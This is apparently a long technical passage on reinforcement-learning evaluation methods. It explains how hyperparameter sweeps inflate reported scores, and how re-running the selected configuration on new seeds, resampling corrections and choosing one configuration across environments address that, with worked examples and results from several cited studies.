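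In an example from Dodge and colleagues, logistic regression classified the sentiment of sentences better than a neural network for budgets up to about ten configurations, and the network did better beyond that. They also plotted performance against training time, and the best of three ways of representing words depended on whether the budget was two hours, one day or ten days.

The formulas assume that the researcher drew the configurations independently at random, so they don't apply to an optimiser's trials, where later choices depend on earlier scores.

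### Choosing and scoring on the same runs

A budget curve removes the advantage of a larger search only when readers compare the methods at the same number of configurations, k. Even then, the curve is too high because the scores include noise. A and B both truly score 1,000 at every budget, but the unbiased formula gives them the same rising curve on average, ending at 12 configurations for A and 96 for B. The formula is unbiased for the expected highest *noisy* score, so if B's runs are noisier than A's, B's curve rises faster even at equal k.

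The researcher can fix this by choosing configurations on one set of runs and scoring them on another. The configurations are still ranked by their tuning scores, but each $v_{(i)}$ in the formula is replaced with the same configuration's average on new seeds. The curves for A and B would then both be flat at 1,000 on average. This requires new runs for many configurations instead of only the winner, so it can double the compute needed for the sweep.

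Budget curves came into reinforcement learning through offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and doesn't practise during training. Training many agents this way is safe, but finding out which is best may mean trying each one on a real system. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, therefore used the number of trained agents tried in the environment as the budget. They applied the idea to published scores on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. Here are three of the seven methods, including behavioural cloning, which simply copies the recorded actions:

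| Agents tried | Behavioural cloning | CQL | PLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 | 1,475 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 | 1,996 |
| 4 | – | 2,161 | 2,096 |
| 15 | – | 2,603 | 2,507 |
| 30 | – | 2,832 | – |

The dashes appear because the original study tried only 3 configurations of behavioural cloning and 15 of PLAS, against 30 of CQL. CQL's best score is 325 points higher than PLAS's, but its lead falls to 96 when the two methods are compared at 15 configurations each. Behavioural cloning's best score from three configurations is higher than CQL's expected best from four, but we don't know how behavioural cloning would have done with 30. These figures still include some luck because the same scores were used to choose configurations and report results.

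Jackson and colleagues define an offline method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter. The ranges are the same for every dataset, which prevents anyone from in effect proposing a different method for each task. They drew 20 configurations from these ranges, trained one agent with each, and recorded its returns over many episodes. Then they simulated tuning 500 times. In each simulation, they picked 8 of the 20 agents at random and let a bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of trials between options according to how promising they look, try them one episode at a time. They plotted the true average return of the agent that the bandit ranked first after each number of episodes. A lucky episode can lower this curve by making the bandit choose a worse agent, but it cannot inflate the score.

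This suits someone who will use the chosen agent itself. Someone who plans to train the winning configuration again also needs new seeds, because each agent came from a single training run and its average still reflects the luck of that run. The published confidence intervals reflect variation across the 500 simulations, which all drew on the same 20 agents, so they understate how much the curve would change with 20 new agents.

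### How many configurations are enough

*JumpStart* has the most evidence on how the size of a search changes a comparison, but it covers only learning from fixed datasets, both offline reinforcement learning and imitation. The researchers used nearly a million GPU hours to train 162,864 agents with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, half from robot and navigation tasks and half from Atari games. They ran up to 200 trials for each pairing of algorithm and dataset, and scored each trial by its final agent's average performance over 100 episodes.

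Tuning changed the ranking of published methods. On 49 datasets, the researchers compared tuned versions of several methods with the original code, run with the recommended settings or the nearest available ones. The tuned agents scored much higher, and IQL overtook BCQ on both summary measures. Part of the improvement may arise because the old settings were chosen for earlier versions of the datasets. Behavioural cloning, often near the bottom of other rankings, ranked around the middle on the robot and navigation tasks. A version of it that trains only on the better recordings ranked first on Atari.

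The researchers then asked how many trials a smaller search would need to agree with the full 200. On the robot and navigation tasks, most of the gain in the best score came in the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms kept changing. On Atari, the ranking settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best score kept rising. One likely reason is that BCQ scored far below the other four algorithms on Atari (an IQM of 0.05, compared with 0.84 to 0.99), so much of the order was clear early on. Where strong methods score close together, small late gains are enough to change their order.

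Neither curve measures progress reliably. Optimistic bias grows with the number of trials, so some of the late gains on Atari may be luck. Agreement with the 200-trial ranking is 100% at 200 trials by definition, even if that ranking is wrong. The researchers recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. That is reasonable for finding a good agent, but their results suggest it is too few to rank methods that perform similarly.

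Over the whole sweep, scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of 731 algorithm-dataset pairs, or 83% without outlying configurations. The researchers conclude that extra seeds can't make up for a search that tried too few settings.

The bell-curve formulas from earlier sections can turn this into a choice about how to spend a fixed number of runs. Suppose that a method gets 60 runs, that the true scores of its configurations average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100, and that single runs of one configuration vary by the same amount, as they did among the top quarter of *JumpStart*'s configurations. The researcher ranks by the mean:

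| Configurations × seeds | Winner's true score | Winner's reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 × 1 | 1,164 | 1,328 |
| 30 × 2 | 1,167 | 1,250 |
| 20 × 3 | 1,162 | 1,216 |
| 12 × 5 | 1,149 | 1,178 |
| 6 × 10 | 1,121 | 1,133 |

The winning configuration is about equally good when the search covers anywhere from 20 to 60 configurations, and worse when the researcher uses the runs on many seeds of a few configurations. Its reported score changes far more than its true score, so a wide search with few seeds is efficient only if the researcher then scores the winner on new runs.

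*JumpStart* reduced the problem by averaging the top quarter of configurations instead of reporting the best. If all 200 were equally good, the average of the top quarter would be about 1.3 standard deviations too high, compared with 2.7 for the best one. As a check, the researchers trained the 95th-percentile configuration for each pairing with five seeds. The resulting rankings ordered about 97% of algorithm pairs the same way by IQM, and about 92% by the other measure.

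In ordinary reinforcement learning, where agents gather their own data, the best split probably shifts towards more seeds per configuration. When runs either succeed or fail, as with DQN on Cartpole, one or two seeds give little information about a configuration, so it would be better to divide the 60 runs among fewer configurations than the table suggests.

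## Re-running the selected configuration on new seeds

Training the winner of a sweep again on new seeds gives a score that the search had no chance to inflate.

### The two-stage procedure

1. Before the sweep, fix the search space, the metric, the ranking rule and the training length, and choose a set of tuning seeds and a set of test seeds with no number in common.
2. Train every configuration on the tuning seeds and rank them.
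3. Freeze the winner. Nothing about it changes after this, including the network, the training length and the rule for choosing a checkpoint.
4. Train the frozen configuration from scratch on the test seeds.
5. Report only the scores from step 4, and treat the baseline in exactly the same way.

For A and B, the tuning seeds might be 0 to 4 and the test seeds 100 to 129. Re-running both winners adds 60 runs, or 11%, to the 540 runs in the sweeps. Both winners now average 1,000 in expectation. An average of 30 runs has a standard error of 18 points, and the gap between two such averages has a standard error of 26, so a single experiment can still show a modest lead for either method. But B now leads half the time instead of nearly nine times in ten.

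Here, "seeds" covers several kinds of randomness. Eimer and colleagues split the agent's seeds, the starting states, the environment's own randomness and any variations of the environment into tuning and test sets, and ask researchers to list both sets of seeds. *Best Practices*, on AutoML.org, gives the same advice and reminds readers to retrain every method, including baselines, on the test settings.

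Re-running the selected configuration on new seeds for only one method can be worse than not re-running either. Eimer and colleagues warn against comparing a new method's tuning score with a baseline's test score. In the running example, with configurations ranked by the mean of five seeds, that comparison would put B at 1,111 and A at 1,000, a false lead of 111 points. Comparing the tuning scores of both methods would give a false lead of about 38.

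In a search for an extra exploration reward, Metoyer fixed more in advance than is usual, publishing the code, the search settings, the rule for picking a winner and every planned test in a public repository before any search result existed. Readers can therefore check that the choice didn't change after the scores came in. The search used seeds numbered from 1000 and 3000, the re-runs of the finalists used seeds from 1900 and 3900, and the final evaluation used seeds 2000 to 2019.

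### Why new seeds remove the bias

Let D stand for all the scores in the sweep. The ranking rule turns D into a winner w, so once D is known, w is fixed. The new runs of w have scores $y_1, \dots, y_n$ with average $\bar y$. They depend on which configuration won, but the luck in D has no effect on them, so

$$E[\bar y \mid D] = \mu_w \quad\text{and therefore}\quad E[\bar y - \mu_w] = 0$$

The tuning score $x_w$ is biased because it helped determine which configuration was selected. The argument for the re-run score doesn't depend on the number of configurations, so that score is unbiased after a sweep of 12 or 96. If the researcher reports the mean, this holds for any distribution of scores. The median of a few scores from a skewed distribution can be slightly biased even without selection.

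The argument fails if the reported average includes the tuning runs. Patterson and colleagues repeat a complaint by Jordan and colleagues that the two-stage procedure wastes compute by discarding the sweep's runs. In the running example, though, adding the selected configuration's five tuning runs to its 30 new ones would reduce the standard error only from 18 to 17 points, and would bring back 10 points of bias for A and 16 for B.

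Re-running on new seeds also gives a biased estimate if the researcher reacts to the test scores. Suppose the first re-run is disappointing, so the researcher re-runs the winner on another 30 seeds and reports the better average. That adds about 10 points of bias. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter, 2017) recommends that people who run an automatic tuner several times use the training data to choose among the resulting configurations and score only the chosen one on the test data, because choosing on the test data would bias the result.

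### What the re-run leaves in place

Take a method with 48 configurations whose true scores average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100, and let single runs of one configuration vary by 100 points as before. The researcher runs five seeds of each and ranks by the mean. The formulas for unequal configurations give these averages:

| Quantity | Score |
|---|---|
| Winner's tuning score | 1,245 |
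| Best true score in the sweep | 1,223 |
| Winner's true score, which a re-run estimates | 1,204 |

The re-run measures how good the frozen configuration is. As an estimate of how good the method can be at its best, it is about 20 points too low, while the tuning score is too high by roughly the same amount. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of picking the best option after a randomized experiment, gives an identity linking bias and regret. It implies that an unbiased estimate of the selected option's value falls short of the truly best option's value by the regret.

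More test runs don't help with this. With 360 runs, a 95% confidence interval extends only about 10 points on either side, so an interval centered on 1,204 would exclude 1,223. Patterson and colleagues call such certainty unwarranted because the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about which configuration is best.

A re-run also keeps any real advantage of a larger search, which only an equal search removes.

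### Dividing 600 runs

Suppose the researcher has enough compute for 600 runs of this method, which has 48 configurations. One option is to train each configuration on 12 seeds, which takes 576 runs, and skip the re-run. Another is to train each on five seeds, which takes 240 runs and leaves 360 for re-running the winner. A third is to start with five seeds each, train the six leading configurations on 30 more seeds each (180 runs), pick the one with the best average over all 35 of its runs, and train it on 180 new seeds.

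| Plan | Bias if all are tied | Bias if true scores vary by 100 | Regret if true scores vary by 100 | Standard error of reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seeds each, no re-run | 64 | 18 | 9 | 29 |
| 5 seeds each, 360 new runs of the winner | 0 | 0 | 19 | 5 |
| 5 seeds each, 6 finalists, 180 new runs of the best | 0 | 0 | about 4 | 7 |

Skipping the re-run gives a biased and imprecise score, but it leads to a better choice of configuration than using 360 runs to re-run the winner, because twelve seeds per configuration rank the configurations more accurately than five. The reported score needs far fewer than 360 re-runs, since halving them raises its standard error only from 5 points to 7. Moving runs back to the sweep, with ten seeds for each configuration and 120 re-runs, lowers the regret to about 10 points and gives the reported score a standard error of 9.

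The plan with finalists does better because it stops running configurations that have almost no chance of winning. It can use both the old runs and the 30 additional ones to choose among the finalists, because none of these runs enter the reported score.

The selected configuration still needs a final set of runs on new seeds after the finalists are re-run. If the researcher stops after the finalists' 30 new runs and reports the highest of the six averages, the same runs both pick the winner and score it. Each average is unbiased on its own, but the highest of the six tends to be too high. With a standard error of 18 points per average, the bias is about 23 points when the true scores are all equal and less than 10 when they vary by 100. The highest of 48 five-seed means has a much larger bias, 100 points, for the same reason. Metoyer's paper therefore labels the finalists' re-run score a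 selection score and bases its conclusions on the later runs. Re-running the six finalists in that paper took 120 training runs, compared with 1,440 for the search.

### More seeds or more configurations

In *Quantity vs. Quality*, Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020) tuned PPO by random search with a fixed number of training runs, comparing one, three and five seeds per configuration. They repeated the whole search 40 times on Cartpole and 15 times on Pendulum, and trained each search's winning configuration 20 times with different seeds. The table gives the winners' average reward over training, where higher is better.

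| Seeds per configuration | Cartpole, 25 runs | Cartpole, 50 | Cartpole, 100 | Pendulum, 25 | Pendulum, 50 | Pendulum, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 130 | 139 | −482 | −474 | −449 |
| 3 | 86 | 103 | 123 | −546 | −511 | −490 |
| 5 | 70 | 89 | 106 | −694 | −578 | −445 |

A budget of 25 runs covers 25 configurations with one seed each, but only five with five seeds each. Hertel and colleagues conclude that single runs beat repeated ones on both tasks. On Pendulum with 100 runs, however, five seeds did slightly better, although the results of the different searches overlapped heavily.

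The wide search ranges probably favored running each configuration only once. On Cartpole, the search drew the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards, evenly between 0 and 1, although usual values are close to 1. When most configurations are poor, trying more of them matters more than measuring each one well. In a narrower search around good settings, the true scores would be closer together and extra seeds would help more.

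The best searches in the study instead used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and uses it to propose the next configuration. The version that allowed for noise in the scores reached 158 on Cartpole and −387 on Pendulum with 100 single runs. At the end, it chose the configuration with the best predicted score instead of the best observed one. Because the model smooths over neighbouring configurations, one lucky run has less influence on the choice.

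Eggensperger and colleagues studied whether tuned configurations hold up on new seeds, though outside reinforcement learning. They tuned a randomized solver for logic puzzles on a single puzzle, so that only the seeds differed between tuning and testing, and then measured the chosen configurations on 1,000 new seeds. Tuning on one fixed seed quickly produced the best tuning score, but that score did not carry over to the new seeds. Tuning on 10 or 100 fixed seeds was slower, but the results carried over better. The tuner's standard setting did best. It adapts the number of seeds and runs the most on configurations that look best, as a researcher does by hand with finalists.

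The 2023 results of Eimer and colleagues support the same conclusion for reinforcement learning, since tuning every configuration on more than three seeds often did not improve the test score. Their DEHB searches, and one of the searches that Hertel and colleagues tested, drop weaker configurations along the way, but they give the remaining ones longer training runs, not more seeds. The case for giving finalists extra seeds therefore rests on the solver experiment and the arithmetic above.

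### Bootstrapped tuning

A researcher who wants to know how much the whole procedure varies could repeat it with new seeds each time. For B, 100 repetitions of the sweep would take 48,000 runs. Patterson and colleagues propose a cheap imitation, called bootstrapped two-stage tuning. It uses only the runs that the sweep already has:

1. For each configuration, draw N of its N runs at random, with repeats allowed, and average them.
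2. Take the highest of these averages.
3. Repeat many times, and report the mean and the spread of the results.

They present this as a way of overcoming maximization bias and suggest that it needs fewer runs per configuration, perhaps ten instead of 30. But the inequality behind the bias applies to the resampling as well. Let $x_k$ be configuration k's average in the sweep, $x_k^*$ its average in one resample, and $E^*$ the average over all possible resamples of the same runs. A resampled average has no bias of its own, so $E^*[x_k^*] = x_k$. Therefore

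$$E^*\big[\max_k x_k^*\big] \;\ge\; \max_k E^*[x_k^*] \;=\; \max_k x_k$$

The winner's original score is already too high on average, and the bootstrapped estimate is at least as high. Each resample is used both to pick a winner and to score it, which repeats the original error and adds some noise. With five-seed means, the bias rises from 73 to roughly 100 points for A and from 111 to roughly 155 for B, so the false gap between the methods also grows.

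A small example shows the mechanism. Configuration P scores 900, 1,000 and 1,250 on seeds 1, 2 and 3, for an average of 1,050. Configuration Q scores 1,020, 1,030 and 1,040, for an average of 1,030. To keep it short, each resample draws the same three seeds for both:

| Seeds drawn | P's average | Q's average | Winner's score in the draw | Winner's score on the seeds left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
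| 1, 1, 3 | 1,017 | 1,027 | Q, 1,027 | 1,030 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 967 | 1,027 | Q, 1,027 | 1,040 |
| 2, 3, 3 | 1,167 | 1,037 | P, 1,167 | 900 |
| 1, 3, 3 | 1,133 | 1,033 | P, 1,133 | 1,000 |

Over all 27 possible draws, the winner's score in the draw averages 1,073, which is above the 1,050 that won the sweep.

The resamples still show how uncertain the choice is. P wins 16 of the 27 resamples and Q wins 11, so these runs give only a weak reason to prefer P. A researcher with 48 configurations could count wins the same way and take the most frequent winners as finalists.

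### Scoring on the runs left out

The last column of the table gives the winner's corrected score, computed only on the runs that each resample leaves out. Sampling N runs with replacement almost always leaves some out, and those runs had no part in choosing the winner, so this applies the two-stage argument within each resample. In the example, the left-out scores average 988 over the 21 draws that leave out at least one run.

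*Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method, called bootstrap bias corrected cross-validation, for models trained on fixed datasets. Nested cross-validation, the usual safeguard in that field, repeats the whole search for each part of the data that it holds out for testing. The bootstrap method resamples the predictions that the search has already made, so it trains no additional models. It estimated the bias about as accurately as nested cross-validation.

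Their version resamples single data points. Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues (2024) describe a method that more closely matches a sweep in *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML*. They resample whole folds, the parts into which cross-validation divides the data, and store the scores in a table with one row per fold and one column per configuration. In a sweep, each row would be a seed. For each resample, they draw rows with replacement, average each column over the drawn rows, pick the column with the best average, and record that column's average over the rows not drawn. The mean of the recorded scores is the estimate, and their percentiles give a confidence interval.

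Paraschakis and colleagues compared nine methods and variants on simulated data and on 11 real classification datasets, training on 50 or 500 examples. Both left-out methods beat all the others at producing narrow intervals that contained the true performance at the stated rate. Resampling folds did as well as resampling single data points and took less computation.

These experiments do not cover reinforcement learning runs. Runs suit the method better in one respect, because runs with different seeds are independent, whereas folds share most of their training data. But a sweep has very few rows. With five seeds, a resample contains about 3.4 different ones on average, so it chooses a winner less well than the full sweep does. In the example with 48 configurations whose true scores vary by 100, the left-out estimate would be about 12 points below the winner's true score, while the tuning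 score is 41 points above it. About 4% of resamples draw all five seeds and leave nothing out, so the researcher must skip them. The percentile interval would also be very wide, because each recorded score averages only one or two runs.

The left-out estimate describes the average result of the selection procedure, since different resamples pick different configurations. If a researcher has settled on one configuration and has the compute for 30 new runs, those runs measure its performance more directly. Left-out scoring is most useful when a single run takes days or when the researcher has only the saved scores from an old sweep.

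### Corrections that use no new runs

Shrinkage pulls every score towards the average of the sweep. If $\bar x$ is that average, s the standard error of each score and t the standard deviation of the true scores, the corrected score is

$$v_k = \bar x + \frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\,(x_k - \bar x)$$

If the true scores and the noise are both normally distributed, the fraction is the share of a winner's lead that is real on average. The researcher estimates $t^2$ by subtracting $s^2$ from the variance of the scores in the sweep. In the example with 48 configurations, the fraction is five sixths, so the winner's score of 1,245 shrinks to 1,204, which is its true score on average. When all configurations are tied, as in the sweep of B, the estimate of $t$ is close to zero and nearly the whole lead disappears, which is correct because the lead is only noise.

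Shrinkage fails when the true scores don't follow a bell curve. Suppose that 47 configurations have a true score of 1,000 and one has 1,300. With five seeds each, the best one almost always wins, and its average score is close to 1,300, with almost no bias. But the estimated spread is small because the other 47 are identical, so shrinkage lowers the winner's score to about 1,150. When half the configurations never learn, the failures make t large, so shrinkage removes almost none of the winner's bias.

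Another approach is to estimate the bias by resampling and subtract it. The simplest version estimates the bias as the average amount by which the resampled maximum exceeds the original one. For A and B, this removes only a little over a third of the bias. Resampling treats the observed scores as the true ones, and one configuration's observed score is already well above the rest, so there are fewer near-ties in which chance can raise the maximum. More seeds hardly help, since even with very many the method would remove only 41% of the bias in a sweep of tied configurations. Berman and colleagues attribute the failure to a kink in the maximum function at a tie, where they explain that the standard bootstrap is inconsistent, meaning that more data doesn't bring it to the right answer.

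They tested nine kinds of correction on simulated experiments with two options and between 20 and 100 observations in total, 20,000 times for each setting. They describe the true gap between the options as a multiple of the standard deviation of single observations, which for a sweep would be the standard deviation of single runs. No method was best throughout:

- When the options were tied or close, cross-fitting had the least bias. It chooses on one half of the data and scores on the other half, swaps the halves, and averages the two scores.
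- When the gap was 0.8 standard deviations or more, the uncorrected score was the best estimate. There was little bias left to remove, and every correction added noise.
- Between these extremes, resampling often gave low overall error, but the result depended on a setting that the user has to choose.

One form of resampling draws fewer observations than the dataset contains. With 100 observations, one of the settings that Berman and colleagues tried draws only seven at a time. In ties and near-ties, this setting subtracted too much, so scores were too low on average. They found no theoretical guidance for choosing how many observations to draw, so a researcher could not know beforehand whether the correction would be too strong or too weak.

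Methods that split the data also choose worse. For two configurations whose true scores differ by Δ, with n runs each and a single-run standard deviation of σ, the average regret is

$$\Delta \cdot \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}\right)$$

where Φ is again the chance that a standard normal number falls below the given value. With a gap of 50 points, σ of 100 and ten runs each, this gives 6.6 points. If the researcher chooses on five of the ten runs and keeps the other five for scoring, it rises to 10.7. Shrinkage and subtraction leave the regret alone when every configuration has the same number of equally noisy runs, because they don't change the order.

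Berman and colleagues also simulated up to ten options with data resembling an online testing platform. Cross-fitting again had the least bias when there were few options, but shrinkage and resampling did about as well when there were more. A sweep often has dozens of configurations with five runs each, well outside what they tested. They also point out that corrections make estimates more variable, so a researcher who corrects the scores of both a method and its baseline may no longer be able to tell whether one is really better. Re-running each method's selected configuration on new seeds removes the bias and makes the scores more precise.

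## Choosing one configuration for many environments

Most papers test a method in several environments. If the researcher tunes it separately in each one, every environment needs its own sweep, with enough seeds to find a good configuration there. In 2024, Patterson and colleagues proposed the Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark (CHS), in which the researcher picks one configuration per method and uses it in every environment. This is a harder test for the method, because one configuration has to suit every task, but it needs fewer seeds.

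### The four steps

1. Train every configuration in every environment with a few seeds, such as three.
2. Normalise the scores, so that an environment with large rewards doesn't dominate.
3. Average each configuration's normalised scores over the environments and keep the configuration with the highest average.
4. Train that configuration again in every environment with many more runs, such as 100, and report those runs.

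For step 2, the researcher pools the scores of every run in environment E, from all methods and configurations. If the pool holds n scores, $g_1, \dots, g_n$, the normalised value of a score x is the fraction of them below it:

$$F_E(x) = \frac{\text{number of scores } g_i \text{ below } x}{n}$$

A normalised score of 0.25 means that a quarter of the runs did worse.

Suppose a researcher tries three learning rates with three seeds each in Hopper, Cartpole and Puddle World. In Hopper, the low rate scores 2,500, 2,100 and 1,700, the medium rate 2,300, 1,900 and 1,500, and the high rate 500, 400 and 300. Of these nine scores, eight are below 2,500, six are below 2,100 and four are below 1,700. The low rate's three runs therefore get 8/9, 6/9 and 4/9, which average 0.67. The table gives the mean reward in each environment, with the normalised average in brackets:

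| Learning rate | Hopper | Cartpole | Puddle World | Average normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,100 (0.67) | 22 (0.11) | −220 (0.63) | 0.47 |
| Medium | 1,900 (0.56) | 160 (0.48) | −230 (0.59) | 0.54 |
| High | 400 (0.11) | 220 (0.74) | −620 (0.11) | 0.32 |

Tuning separately in each environment would pick the low rate for Hopper and Puddle World and the high rate for Cartpole. The benchmark picks the medium rate, which does acceptably in every environment, though it isn't the best in any. Averaging the raw rewards would have picked the low rate (634 against 610) because Hopper's rewards are much larger than Cartpole's.

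### Why averaging over environments reduces selection noise

With three seeds in each of six environments, a configuration's average is based on 18 runs instead of three. Averaging over $M$ equally noisy environments divides the standard error by $\sqrt{M}$.

Suppose the researcher tests A and B in six environments like the original one, with five seeds per configuration in each. The standard error of a configuration's average falls from 54 points to 22. The winner's optimistic bias falls from 87 points to 36 for A and from 134 to 55 for B. The re-run in step 4 removes the rest. Tuning separately in each environment and averaging the six winners' scores would not reduce the bias, because each score would still be too high by an average of 87 points for A or 134 for B.

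Averaging scores across environments also makes it easier to pick the right configuration. Suppose a method has 48 configurations, each run three times in each of six environments. Within an environment, repeated runs of one configuration have a standard deviation of 100 points, and so do the true scores of the 48 configurations. Half of the variance in true scores comes from configurations that are better or worse everywhere, and the other half is specific to the environment. If scores are normally distributed, tuning separately in each environment picks a configuration that is on average 30 points worse than the best one there. Choosing the configuration with the highest average over all six environments gives an average score only 8 points below that of the best single choice.

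The separately tuned agents are still better, with an average true score of 1,193 against 1,163, because each has a configuration that suits its environment. The gain in reliability depends on the half of the variance that the environments share. If a configuration's quality in one environment were unrelated to its quality in the others, averaging would shrink the real differences between configurations as fast as the noise.

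### Results from 10,000 simulated experiments

Patterson and colleagues tested the benchmark on the data behind their simulated papers, which cover four methods and six small tasks. In each simulated experiment, they chose one configuration per method using three runs per configuration and task, then scored it with 250 runs per task. In all 10,000 experiments, the ranking by average normalised score was ESARSA, QLearning, DeepQ, DQN, the same as in the full data. When methods were tuned separately for each task, simulated papers often ranked them wrongly even with 30 runs.

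The two simulations differ in more than the number of configurations chosen. The papers with separate tuning were judged on whether the order was right within a single task, and they apparently had no re-runs. The benchmark experiments had 250 re-runs, and their order only had to be right on average over six tasks. Patterson and colleagues point out that the benchmark rankings on individual tasks were less consistent. Some of the benchmark's stability therefore comes from the re-runs and the easier criterion.

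One experiment with the benchmark takes 1,762 processor hours, about 660 for the sweep and 1,100 for the re-runs. Tuning separately for each environment, with ten runs per configuration, takes about 2,208 hours.

For DQN with ten or fewer seeds, selection regret (the paper's "bias") was several times larger when tuning separately for each environment than when using the benchmark. Each approach's regret is relative to its own ideal, so the benchmark's figure is the performance gap to the best single configuration and excludes what a method loses by using one configuration for every environment.

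The benchmark's choice sometimes scored almost 0.4 lower on the 0-to-1 scale than the best configuration for the task. DeepQ looked reliable in every task when tuned separately for each, but with one shared configuration it did worse than random play in Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

In a larger demonstration, Patterson and colleagues settled a disagreement about which kind of random noise DDPG should add to its actions to explore. The options were Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, in which each disturbance resembles the last, and independent Gaussian noise. They tried 36 configurations of each version on all 28 tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, which involve controlling simulated bodies. Three seeds per task gave 84 runs per configuration. They then ran the chosen configuration 30 times per task, or 840 times in total.

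They found no meaningful difference between the two kinds of noise across the suite. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise did better on 10 of the 28 tasks, and by a large margin on only one, making a two-legged walker run. They note that the difference on this task may be a side effect of the shared configuration, which can perform worse on one task in order to perform better on others. One kind of noise could still be better for someone who tunes DDPG for a particular task.

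### Tuning on a subset of environments

A common way to save compute is to tune on a few environments and use the winning configuration on all of them. An early Atari protocol tuned on five of its 57 games. Patterson and colleagues simulated this approach by choosing two of their six tasks at random for tuning. Even with 100 runs per configuration on those two tasks, the ranking of the four methods varied widely between experiments. With three runs per configuration, the ranking was correct in only about 40% of experiments, and the 95% interval for DQN's normalised score on Lunar Lander ran from 0.05 to 0.98.

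Tuning on three or four of the six tasks, again with 100 runs per task, separated DQN from DeepQ but not QLearning from ESARSA. Tuning on all six tasks with three seeds got the ranking right every time, and it took only 18 runs per configuration, compared with 400 for four tasks with 100 seeds. For a sweep of a given size, adding environments is better than adding seeds.

This evidence comes from six tasks chosen to bring out differences between methods. Tuning on a subset should work better when the tasks resemble each other, as they do in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026). The paper tuned every method separately for each domain, a group of five related tasks, using two of the tasks and four seeds, with a similar total number of tuning runs for each method. It then ran all five tasks on 12 new seeds. The new seeds keep lucky tuning runs out of the reported results, but the configuration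 was chosen on two of the five reported tasks.

### Measuring how much a method depends on tuning

The gap between the two ways of tuning is informative in itself. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White define a method's sensitivity as its per-environment tuned score minus its cross-environment tuned score. If $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the normalised score of configuration h in environment e, and there are M environments, then

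$$\Phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{e} \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{M}\sum_{e} \Gamma(e,h)$$

In the example with three learning rates, the average score is 0.68 when each environment uses its best rate and 0.54 when all use the medium rate, so the sensitivity is 0.14. Adkins and colleagues normalise differently, setting the 5th percentile of the observed scores in each environment to 0 and the 95th to 1, but the sensitivity formula works with either scale.

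They used it to study PPO with and without six kinds of normalisation, which rescale the numbers that enter the network or the training updates. Other researchers had recommended some of these for making PPO easier to tune. The study covered five simulated robots and 625 configurations, which combined five values each of four hyperparameters: two learning rates, the entropy coefficient, and a setting that controls how far ahead the agent looks when it estimates future reward. Each version of PPO was run 200 times with each configuration on each robot, for a total of over 4.3 million runs.

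None of the six variants both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. The three that rescale the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action was than usual, raised both. Sensitivity rose more than the score for the two that divide the advantage by a range of recent returns, and less for the third.

The cross-environment score is the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so a change that raises sensitivity more than the tuned score makes a method worse with a single shared configuration. Those two variants would look like improvements on PPO when tuned in each environment, but like setbacks when one configuration is used for all five robots.

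Although the robots are fairly similar, plain PPO had a different best configuration on each one, and the best entropy coefficient ranged from 0.001 to 0.1. Dropping any one robot from the analysis changed the numbers but mostly didn't change how the variants compared with plain PPO. The researchers excluded configurations that failed numerically in more than 10% of runs and averaged the others over only the runs that didn't fail, so the scores leave out some failures that a user would encounter.

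The same sensitivity can come from one hyperparameter or from many, so Adkins and colleagues also count how many must be tuned separately in each environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. For some variants of PPO, tuning three of the four hyperparameters gave nearly all the benefit, while other variants kept improving until all four were tuned.

Noise inflates the sensitivity calculated from an ordinary sweep, because luck raises the average of the per-environment maxima more than it raises the maximum of the cross-environment averages. In the six-environment version of the running example, where no hyperparameter matters, the researcher would measure a sensitivity of about 50 points for A and 80 for B. This error is small with 200 runs per configuration, but with five seeds, a larger or noisier search would make a method look harder to tune than it is. Choosing configurations on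 one set of runs and scoring them on another avoids this error.

*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) reports sensitivity alongside the best score for each task. One of its SAC variants, SAC-λ-R, had a clearly higher peak score than the original and about the same sensitivity. By the rearranged formula, it should also do better with one configuration for every task. Another variant had the second-highest peak but higher sensitivity, so its advantage would shrink with a single configuration.

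### Whether good values transfer

In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron and colleagues studied whether the hyperparameter values that work best in one situation also work best in another. They trained two agents, DER and DrQ(ε), on 26 Atari games. Both agents are versions of DQN adapted to small amounts of data. The researchers varied 12 kinds of hyperparameter with five seeds per setting, for a total of about 108,000 runs.

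A score for each hyperparameter can measure how much the ranking of its values changes between situations. The values are ranked in each situation, and the difference between each value's best and worst rank is divided by the largest possible difference. The score is the average of these results over all the values. It is 0 if the ranking never changes and close to 1 if it changes as much as it can.

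By this score, good hyperparameter values mostly carried over from one agent to the other, but mostly not from 100,000 steps of training to 40 million frames (10 million steps). They carried over worst between games. For example, with DrQ(ε) and the longer training, a batch size of four was best on Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest, and worst on nearly all the other games. The amount of training could also reverse which values did better. After 100,000 steps, updating the network at every step was best and updating at every sixth step did poorly, but with the longer training every sixth step was much better.

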